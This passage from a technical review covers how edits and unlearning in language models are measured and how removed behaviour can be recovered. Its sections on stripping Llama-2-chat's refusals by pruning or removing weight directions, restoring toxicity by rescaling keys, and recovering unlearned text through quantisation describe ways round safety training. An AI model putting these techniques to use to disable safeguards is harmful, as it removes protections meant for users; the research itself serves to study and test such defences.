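The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns. It holds about 0.7% of the model's weights, and a ROME edit generally changes every weight in it. The edit's sparsity is therefore about 99.3% when measured over the whole model and close to zero when measured over the matrix. Rank is informative only when there are few edits, because each edit can add a direction. The 2,000 sequential edits described earlier could use all 1,600 directions in the matrix. The rank of a MEMIT update can be as high as the number of facts it inserts. The one direction changed by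 a single edit is easier to detect, which also makes the edit easier to undo.

### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that some unlearning experiments use. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, whose product is the update:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. Every column of the product $BA$ is a weighted sum of the $r$ columns of $B$, so its rank cannot exceed $r$. The experimenter chooses $r$ before training, so a low rank here is not evidence of how the model stores the target.

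With $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the full matrix contains, but the product of its two small matrices generally changes all 16.8 million weights. Papers often quote the 0.4% figure, which readers can easily mistake for the share of weights that changed.

Merging a LoRA update into BF16 weights can obscure how many weights and directions it uses. Rounding each merged weight separately erases many small changes and leaves an irregular error in the others. The difference between the original and merged models can then be sparse and have nearly full rank, even though the LoRA update was dense and had a rank of 8.

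### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues studied models trained by reinforcement learning without LoRA, and concluded that the training changes a small subset of weights but that these changes span almost every direction. In the four models whose ranks they report, the update matrices averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except that the normalisation layers hardly changed.

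A large matrix with non-zero entries scattered over a fifth of its positions nearly always has full rank, and rounding would produce such a pattern from many dense updates, so these results are less surprising than they seem. Without the singular values or the stable rank, we can't tell whether a few directions account for most of the change.

A high measured rank also does not mean that the new behaviour needs that many directions. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report that found LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even with a rank of one. Full fine-tuning can change the weights in any direction, so it may use more directions than the behaviour needs.

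### How much of a model refusal depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how few weights or directions one would have to remove from Llama-2-chat, an open chat model from 2023, to stop it refusing harmful requests. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They then selected the weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

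Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the non-refusal rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50% (the original model scored 58%). These zeroed weights excluded the shared weights. Removing the top-scoring weights for refusal without that exclusion lowered accuracy to about 35%.

They did the same with directions. They took the output directions most important for refusal, subtracted whatever overlapped with those most important for ordinary tasks, and removed what was left. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix was enough to weaken refusal. When they used only the top six refusal directions in one configuration, the model failed to refuse 71% of plainly worded harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 58%. Their test counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so some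 of these answers may have been useless.

These percentages describe a set of weights whose removal is enough to break refusal, but the model may store other information relevant to refusing elsewhere. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal and fine-tuning the rest on harmless instructions. After 50 examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests, whether they had frozen none of the weights or 48% of them. Freezing 67% lowered the figure only to 85%. Freezing helped more with 10 examples, reducing the figure from 53% to 23%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. If so, a behaviour can disappear even though the weights that support it are unchanged. An edit can suppress a fact without erasing it in the same way.

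### Coordinates and neurons

Sparsity depends on the coordinates in which someone writes a matrix down. Rotating the output coordinates of the diagonal update above by a random angle in all 4,096 dimensions would turn it into a matrix with almost no zeros. Its sparsity would fall from 99.98% to about zero, but its singular values, and therefore its rank and stable rank, would stay the same. (Stretching some coordinates more than others can alter the stable rank, though never the rank.)

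The coordinates of a transformer's hidden activation are partly arbitrary, because an experimenter can rotate them and adjust the neighbouring matrices without changing the function the model computes. When Zhu and colleagues applied such rotations, different training runs no longer showed unusual overlap in the weight positions they changed.

The coefficients inside an MLP block are different. The non-linear function acts on each one separately, so mixing them would change what the block computes. Each coefficient, with its key and value vectors, is called a neuron. For an MLP matrix, counting the neurons whose vectors changed is therefore less arbitrary than counting individual weights. (Wei and colleagues use the word "neuron" for a single weight, so their 3% is not a share of neurons in this sense.)

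A neuron count is also meaningful if single neurons do recognisable jobs. For years many researchers thought that they mostly didn't, because networks seemed to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the classic evidence for this had been misread. In preliminary audits of one 32-billion-weight model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers.

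Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different times. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Rewriting that neuron's output vector to change the Gospel's author would probably also affect the model's answer about the password cracker.

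How many neurons a model needs at a time is also in dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks ("experts") of a 35-billion-weight model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if the same rise in loss was allowed. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

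More importantly for editing, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons represent extra features through superposition, but expects superposition in the hidden activations between blocks. Neurons can therefore be interpretable even if no small group of them stores a whole fact.

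## Measuring what else the model now does differently

Two edits can have the same L2 distance, sparsity and rank and still affect a model's answers very differently. Researchers therefore also test whether the edited model gives the new answer and whether related answers have stayed the same. The standard tests take little compute but miss many side effects.

### Three tests of one edited fact

One record in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Meng and colleagues test this kind of edit by comparing the probabilities that the edited model assigns to the two languages.

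| Test | Example prompt | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | "English" is more likely than "French" |
| Paraphrase | An unrelated sentence, then: Danielle Darrieux, a native | "English" is more likely than "French" |
| Neighbourhood | The native language of Montesquieu is | "French" is more likely than "English" |

Each record has two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts, and a method's score on a test is the share of prompts that its edited models pass. Meng and colleagues combine the efficacy score (ES), paraphrase score (PS) and neighbourhood score (NS) in a harmonic mean:

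$$S = \frac{3}{1/\text{ES} + 1/\text{PS} + 1/\text{NS}}$$

The harmonic mean of the three scores is low if any one of them is low. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 100% on efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrases, but only 10.3% on neighbourhood prompts, because the model had learned to give the new answer for almost every subject. The ordinary average of these scores is 69, while the harmonic mean is 25.5. ROME's harmonic mean was 91.5.

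### Side effects that the neighbourhood test misses

The neighbourhood test only checks which of two answers is more likely. For example, a model might give "French" a probability of 0.60 and "English" 0.05 for Montesquieu, and editing Darrieux might change these to 0.30 and 0.25. The model would pass both before and after the edit, even though the probability of the right answer had halved.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, propose measuring the change over the whole vocabulary with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(w)$ is the original model's probability for the next token $w$ and $P^*(w)$ is the edited model's,

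$$\text{KL} = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if no probability changed. For Montesquieu it is about 0.25 if we treat all other tokens as a single outcome. It also captures changes in the probabilities of words that were not part of the edit. For example, after a ROME edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, GPT-2-medium favoured words such as "Vatican" when the Louvre was mentioned.

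CounterFact+, a test set from the same researchers, makes the neighbourhood prompts harder by putting the edited statement in front of each one. For example, the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it has to name Montesquieu's. The table gives the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J.

| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on each weight's change | 79% | 54% |
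| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. ROME lost 46 points, so more than half of its drop is a side effect of the edit that the original test did not detect. The KL divergence rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT. These ratios are more informative than the published values, which are over a thousand times too small to be consistent with the probability changes the paper reports. This may be because the software averaged over the roughly 50,000 vocabulary tokens instead of summing.

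Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested how strongly the neighbourhood score responds to changes in a model. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, varying its penalty for disturbing ordinary text by a factor of 10,000. Between the strongest and weakest penalties, the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.55 and the share of prompts with an unchanged top token fell from 95% to 74%. With the strongest penalty, the edited model's neighbourhood score was slightly higher than the unedited model's. KL divergence was the more sensitive measure here, although they computed it only for the first token after each prompt.

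### Facts that should change as a consequence

An edit can also change too little. After an edit that makes Los Angeles the host of the next Olympic Games, the model should answer "no" when asked whether Tokyo will host them. Papers on editing call this carry-over to related questions portability. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports portability tests of GPT-J after counterfactual edits. ROME succeeded on 99.2% of the edited facts, and on 74.1% when the question used another name for the subject. It scored 16.1% on questions that required a logical implication of the edit, barely above the unedited model's 14.8%. It scored 29.2% on questions that required further reasoning, against 18.6% for the unedited model.

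GPT-J drew many more of these inferences when the new fact was in its prompt. A method that put the fact and relevant examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 59.0% and 61.5% on the same two tests. The examples may have helped with the form of the answers, but the gap suggests that ROME gave the model a response to certain questions rather than a fact it could reason with.

The paper also reports tests on questions that keep the subject and change the relation, such as asking for the previous Olympic host instead of the next one. On one such set, ROME left only 37% of the model's answers unchanged. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can't reveal this problem because they keep the relation and change the subject. The problem is likely with ROME because its key comes from the subject's last token. When the subject comes first in a sentence, the key is computed before the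 relation appears, so every question about that subject triggers the edit equally.

### Free-form answers

Most of these tests measure a few tokens under controlled conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the correct answers one at a time, and let the model answer again in its own words. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. ROME scored 58.5%. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because average scores on CounterFact also fell from 96.5% to 55.7% under the new procedure.

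Two shortcuts in the usual procedure inflated the scores most. One is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after being given the correct tokens before it. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that would have started with "Illinois" still gets credit for the last three words. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Llama-3-8B generated its own answers to bare questions after a ROME edit, it scored 95.4% with the cut-off and 47.8% without it.

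Many of the failed answers started correctly and then repeated themselves or added something false. Some of the drop therefore came from models not stopping, rather than not learning the fact. Adding instructions before the question helps models stop, and it raised ROME's score without the cut-off to 55.6%.

### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit tries to rule out side effects mathematically. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a sample of what the model should preserve, and make them the columns of a matrix $K_0$. If $\Delta W K_0 = 0$, the edited matrix gives exactly the same output as before for every one of those keys. The method restricts updates to those that meet this condition:

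1. It computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$. A large eigenvalue marks a direction that the preserved keys use heavily.
2. It collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero in a matrix $\hat{U}$ and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$. Multiplying a key by $P$ deletes the part that lies in the heavily used directions.
3. It considers only updates of the form $\Delta W = MP$, and chooses the matrix $M$ that minimises

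$$\|(W + MP)K_1 - V_1\|_F^2 + \|MPK_p\|_F^2 + \|MP\|_F^2$$

Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term inserts the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third limits the size of the update.

A two-dimensional example shows that projection can make an update more specific but larger. Suppose that every preserved key is (1, 0), the new fact's key is (0.6, 0.8), and the edit must change the output for the new key by a vector $r$ of length 1. The smallest update that does this has an L2 distance of 1, but it also changes the preserved outputs by $0.6r$. The projected update can respond only to the second coordinate, so it leaves the preserved outputs unchanged but needs an L2 distance of 1.25. If the new key were also (1, 0), no projected update could insert the fact.

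The guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and only if the discarded eigenvalues are exactly zero. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has no zero eigenvalues, so a strict version of AlphaEdit could not edit anything. In practice the method treats eigenvalues below a small threshold as zero, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, this disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

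The projection may not be the main reason that AlphaEdit works. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen of the more than 14,000 directions in a layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceed the default threshold, so the projection changes almost nothing. Switching it off hardly affected efficacy, paraphrase or neighbourhood scores in most settings, whereas weakening the penalty on the size of the update made all three collapse. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and paraphrase scores, as the two-dimensional case would suggest.

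AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT when edits accumulated. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues report 98.9% efficacy and a neighbourhood score of 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", obtained nearly the same AlphaEdit scores, and found that performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Even at 2,000 edits, though, the neighbourhood score was about 20 points below the unedited model's 89.5%. (Whether AlphaEdit changes the weights that store a fact, its localisation precision, is a separate question.)

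### Small updates with wide effects

A single edit can ruin a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes applying edits from CounterFact to GPT-J with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one weight matrix. The researchers applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured the perplexity of the result. Some edits raised perplexity dramatically, and one high-perplexity model produced only meaningless text when the researchers tried it.

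*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) both examine why ROME causes collapse. The latter attributes single-edit collapse to ROME's original code, which used two different versions of the subject's key in one update, and to the unusual activations that models produce for the first token of a text. The damage may come from the denominator of ROME's update formula, $k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$, which is always positive when the two keys are the same but can come close to zero when they differ, making the update very large. The edits that caused collapse were small in rank and in the number of weights changed, but probably not in L2 distance. Using one version of the key consistently prevented the sudden collapses, although performance still declined as edits accumulated.

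In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In 2025, researchers produced this effect with a rank-one LoRA adapter. Such an adapter can change a matrix's output along only one direction, but inputs on any subject can trigger the change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses the 2025 setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to investigate how robust the effect is.

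Low rank also doesn't limit how far this update moves the weights. LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices by a scaling factor, which was 256 for the rank-one adapter. A rank-one update with a large scaling factor can move the weights further than a high-rank update with a small one.

### Predicting which abilities a model loses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared weight measures with KL divergence as predictors of forgetting. They first trained a small image network to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

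For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the digits, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| L2 distance weighted by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
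| Largest singular value of the weight update | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between hidden activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |

The KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than any weight measure, even though the researchers computed it only on the new task. Sparsity and rank couldn't predict forgetting, because every update had full rank and the apparent sparsity disappeared when the researchers trained in 32-bit precision. They did not report the unweighted L2 distance.

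A further experiment suggests that the link is causal. The odd-or-even task has many correct sets of answers, since the network may name any even digit when shown an even one. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers would require the smallest KL divergence and fine-tuned the network on those. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, which had previously done best.

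The evidence from language models is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models and datasets, which means a straight-line fit would explain 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the difference. The comparison with weight measures covers only the image network. "Forgetting" here also means accidental loss of other abilities, so these results do not show whether a deliberately removed behaviour would stay removed.

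### Comparison at matched utility

A method that damages a model enough will always appear to remove the target. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its abilities scores about 25%, the same as one that has lost only its dangerous knowledge. A method that barely changes the model will appear very specific. Liu and colleagues, who varied MEMIT's penalty, also compared ten editors on CounterFact. WISE had the lowest KL divergence, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

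A fair comparison of methods holds utility constant. Suppose that a model scores 65% on WMDP and 62% on a general-knowledge test. Method A lowers these scores to 28% and 45%, and method B lowers them to 35% and 61%. A removes more of the target knowledge but does much more damage to general knowledge, so these figures don't show which method is better. The experimenter could run A with fewer steps or a lower learning rate, so that its general-knowledge score is also 61%. If its WMDP score is then 50%, B is the better method at that level of utility.

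Comparing methods at one matched point can still mislead, because A might do better when the developer accepts more damage. Running each method at many strengths and plotting its best results as a curve gives a better comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, with dozens of training settings for each, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities at the same accuracy on the new task.

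The utility test also has to be sensitive enough to detect the damage. Matching on the neighbourhood score would make MEMIT's strongest and weakest penalties look almost equally harmless, although their KL divergences were far apart.

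## Recovering removed behaviour without retraining

An edited or unlearned model can pass all the tests in the last section while the old behaviour remains recoverable. Relearning tests check for this by training the model further, but several simpler tests need no training. Evaluators can compress the model, rescale or delete a few of its weights, read its hidden activations, or search the weights for traces of the update.

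### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A 4-bit format, for example, allows only 16 different values within a group of weights. Developers quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, and doing so could unintentionally undo unlearning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on the News and Books parts of MUSE. In Books, a model must forget the text of the Harry Potter novels but keep its knowledge from a fan wiki. They used gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own and with either ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on it, to protect that knowledge. They then rounded the weights and scored how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text. The table gives the scores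 for Books, where higher means more memorised text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference model | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back most of the removed text in three of the four unlearned models, while rounding to 8 bits had little effect. The retrained reference model's score didn't rise, so the text must have come from what the unlearned models still stored. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave similar results on News.

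Zhang and colleagues report that, averaged over the unlearning methods that protect the retain set, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. They seem to compare each quantised model with the quantised original. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the quantised unlearned model's score of 75.6 is 89% of the quantised original's 85.3, which matches the figure they quote. Comparing it with the full-precision original would give 76%.

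### The rounding arithmetic

The quantiser rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ, which depends on the number of bits $N$ and the largest weight in the group:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the quantisation step is 0.0125 at 4 bits and about 0.00078 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning shifts a weight by 0.0005. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the chance that a weight crosses a boundary is the shift divided by the step, which is 4% at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 96% of the shifted weights therefore round to the same value they would have without unlearning.

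However, each weight that does cross a boundary moves by a full step, which at 4 bits is 25 times the original shift. The average change is therefore the same as before:

$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta} \times \Delta = \delta$$

Suppose 4,096 weights feed one output, every input is 1, and unlearning raises every weight by 0.0005. The output rises by 2.05. After 4-bit rounding, about 164 weights cross a rounding boundary, and together they raise the output by 2.05 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Rounding makes the update sparser and its L2 norm five times as large, but barely changes its effect on this output.

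Zhang and colleagues argue that a weight change must exceed the step size to show up after quantisation, but smaller changes also show up if they cross a rounding boundary. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) correctly states that a change disappears exactly when the old and new weights round to the same value. It adds that the model may revert if this happens to a large share of the changed weights, but it doesn't account for how far the other changed weights jump.

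Measurements also suggest that the share of unchanged weights can't explain recovery by itself. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before and after unlearning MUSE News by gradient ascent with retain-set training. The weights had moved by only 0.00003 on average, and 83% were identical. After rounding, the two models agreed on over 99.9% of weights at 4 bits and about 99% at 8 bits. Yet when Zhang and colleagues applied the same unlearning method to News, the forgetting survived 8-bit rounding. If the overlap was similar in their models, changes to about 1% of the weights were enough to keep the text suppressed. The share that differed in their models was probably higher, because *QUAIL* used one rounding step size for a whole matrix or model, while Zhang and colleagues describe a separate step for each group of weights.

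Random error may better explain why the text returns. The original model still scored 85.3 on Books at 4 bits, so the original behaviour evidently tolerates rounding. The unlearning update may be more fragile if it relies on many small changes in precise proportions, which rounding replaces with a few large jumps. Experimenters could test this by adding random noise to the unlearned weights, without rounding them, and checking whether the text returns.

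### Later results on quantisation and pruning

Later work has reproduced this effect of quantisation but also found exceptions. In Mishra and Mehreen's experiments on News, 4-bit quantisation raised the memorisation score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 0 to 24.4, almost exactly as in the earlier work. They proposed training the unlearned model so that its outputs differ from the original's by a minimum margin. This helped little, since the 4-bit score was at least 24 in every version they tested. The setting they highlight scored 26.1 even before quantisation, so it had not removed much.

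Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, did not see the same recovery. On Books, gradient ascent with either kind of protection brought the memorisation score to 0, where it stayed after 4-bit quantisation. Their NPO models had kept around half of the text at full precision, and quantisation lowered their scores further. These models were the baselines for a test of unlearning with LoRA, which also withstood quantisation. Because the baselines didn't recover the text either, the comparison doesn't show that LoRA prevents recovery. LoRA's clearest benefit was to utility. With NPO and retain-set training, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on retained knowledge with LoRA and 50.2 without it.

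A lower score after quantisation does not always mean that a model knows less. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) point out in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that rounding can make a model write worse, which reduces its overlap with the true text regardless of what it has stored. This probably doesn't explain the scores of zero that Abitante and colleagues found on Books, since their original model still scored 94.8 at 4 bits.

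Several newer unlearning methods largely withstand 4-bit quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP, but some loss of utility. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports no rise in memorisation on Books and a small rise on News, from 1.1 to 5.8. However, the model's score on questions about the forgotten articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Recovery by quantisation therefore seems to depend on the method, its training settings and the test.

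Larger weight changes should be more likely to survive rounding, so Zhang and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. On Books, NPO with retain-set training then scored 0 both before and after 4-bit rounding. However, this approach can badly damage the model's other abilities. With gradient ascent and retain-set training, the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a truthfulness test and from 6.7 to 0 on factual questions. Ranjan and colleagues instead choose layers whose gradients on the forget set are large relative to those on the retain set. They report good utility and less memorisation after quantisation than with competing methods.

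There is less evidence on pruning, which sets weights to zero. Pruning for compression usually removes the smallest weights, so there is no reason to expect it to undo the smallest changes made by unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.08 to 0.0805, 4-bit rounding will probably erase the change, but pruning will leave the weight at 0.0805.

Targeted pruning is a stronger test. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a version of this test that searches for neurons that contribute only to the unlearning, much as Wei and colleagues searched for weights that mattered only for refusal. The masks Holmov and colleagues used to recover edited facts are also a kind of targeted pruning.

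### A toxicity study that restored the old behaviour

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO makes a model less toxic. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the final hidden activations of GPT-2 Medium, then picked out 128 value vectors in the MLP blocks that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting just one from the last layer's activation reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers.

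DPO training reduced the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and nearly all had moved by less than 0.00001 on average. The toxic value vectors were almost unchanged too. They had less influence because the hidden activations no longer matched their keys as well, which made their coefficients smaller.

The shift in activations came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. GPT-2's non-linear function gives most inactive neurons a slightly negative coefficient instead of exactly zero. DPO moved the value vectors of many such neurons slightly in one direction, and the negative coefficients reversed that movement in the block's output. Together, these contributions steered the activation away from the toxic keys. The update stopped the behaviour without removing the vectors that produced it.

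To restore the toxicity, Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic keys by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed about the same. The scaling made the remaining matches between activations and these keys much stronger, which is probably why the toxicity returned. The researchers describe it as enlarging the regions of activation space that trigger the toxic vectors. But they define a region as all the activations that match a key positively, and multiplying the key by 10 doesn't change which activations those are (if we ignore the bias terms, as their formula does).

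The experiment shows that the surviving vectors can still produce toxic text, but a tenfold increase is a large intervention. Applying the same increase to seven unrelated keys, and to the same seven keys in the original model, would help show how much of the rise was a return of the old behaviour. The study covers only one small model and one kind of behaviour.

### Answers in the hidden layers

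Some tests look for the old answer inside the network without changing the weights. The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden activation as if it were the final one and converts it into next-token probabilities. An answer that no longer appears in the output can still have a high probability at an intermediate layer.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether facts they had deleted from GPT-J one at a time could be recovered. Each edit trained the model to reply with a meaningless word. They allowed the attacker 20 guesses, since a person whose phone number appears in a list of 20 would hardly consider it deleted. One attack collected the most likely tokens from several layers, and another the tokens whose probabilities changed most between neighbouring layers.

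After ROME edits on CounterFact, the better of the two attacks found the deleted answer 38% of the time, or 18% with only one guess. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the hidden layers, worked 29% of the time. MEMIT edits were more vulnerable: attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time on zsRE, a set of short factual questions.

When ROME inserted a false answer instead of a meaningless word, the first attack found the true answer 99% of the time on CounterFact, but only 21% on zsRE. The 99% figure may partly reflect guessing. If an edit changes someone's native language from French to English, the model will probably still predict languages, and French is likely to be among 20 guesses whether or not the model remembers anything about that person. Running the same attack on a model that never knew the facts would show how many successes come from guessing.

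Patil and colleagues also tried to protect the hidden layers. They trained ROME edits to make the probabilities at intermediate layers as even as possible, which reduced the success of the two hidden-layer attacks on CounterFact to about 2%. Rephrased questions still recovered the answer 28% of the time.

Changing the prompt can also recover knowledge after unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning makes a model attend less to certain important words in a question. Emphasising those words in the prompt and taking only the model's most likely answer recovered about twice as much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge as repeatedly sampling answers.

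Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for stored knowledge in the weights instead of the activations. They listed the tokens that individual vectors in two open models promote, and found hundreds of vectors that each seemed to encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these concept vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to recover it.

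This is stronger evidence than an unchanged vector alone, because it also shows that the vector matters. But the benchmark includes only concepts for which Hong and colleagues could find a suitable vector. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that many facts may be spread over several vectors and layers, and deleting one vector would do less to remove those facts.

### A score for what the hidden layers retain

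Lee, Kim and Jo offer a way to turn hidden traces into a score. Their Unlearning Depth Score compares the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model. It has two stages:

1. The experimenter gives the original model a question from the forget set, together with the answer. At one layer, the experimenter replaces its hidden activations with those of the retrained model and records how much the log-probability of the answer falls. Call this fall $r_l$ for layer $l$. A large fall means that the original model's activations at that layer carry knowledge that the retrained model lacks.
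2. The experimenter repeats this with the activations of the unlearned model and calls the fall $u_l$. If unlearning has removed the knowledge from that layer, $u_l$ should be about as large as $r_l$.

The score combines all the layers where $r_l$ exceeds 0.05:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l r_l \cdot \text{clip}(u_l / r_l,\, 0,\, 1)}{\sum_l r_l}$$

"Clip" replaces ratios below 0 with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. If $r_l$ is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, while $u_l$ is 1 at both, the score is (1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

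Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score on 30 models trained on the TOFU forget set and 30 trained without it. For a random pair with one model from each group, the score ranks the two correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 93% for a score based on the logit lens and 89% for extraction strength.

These 60 models had not undergone unlearning, and unlearning can create a further difficulty. For instance, RMU randomises activations, and the original model might fail to decode them even if the unlearned model still stores the answer. The score would then be too high. The score also requires a retrained reference model, so it can't be applied to WMDP.

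### Updates that give themselves away

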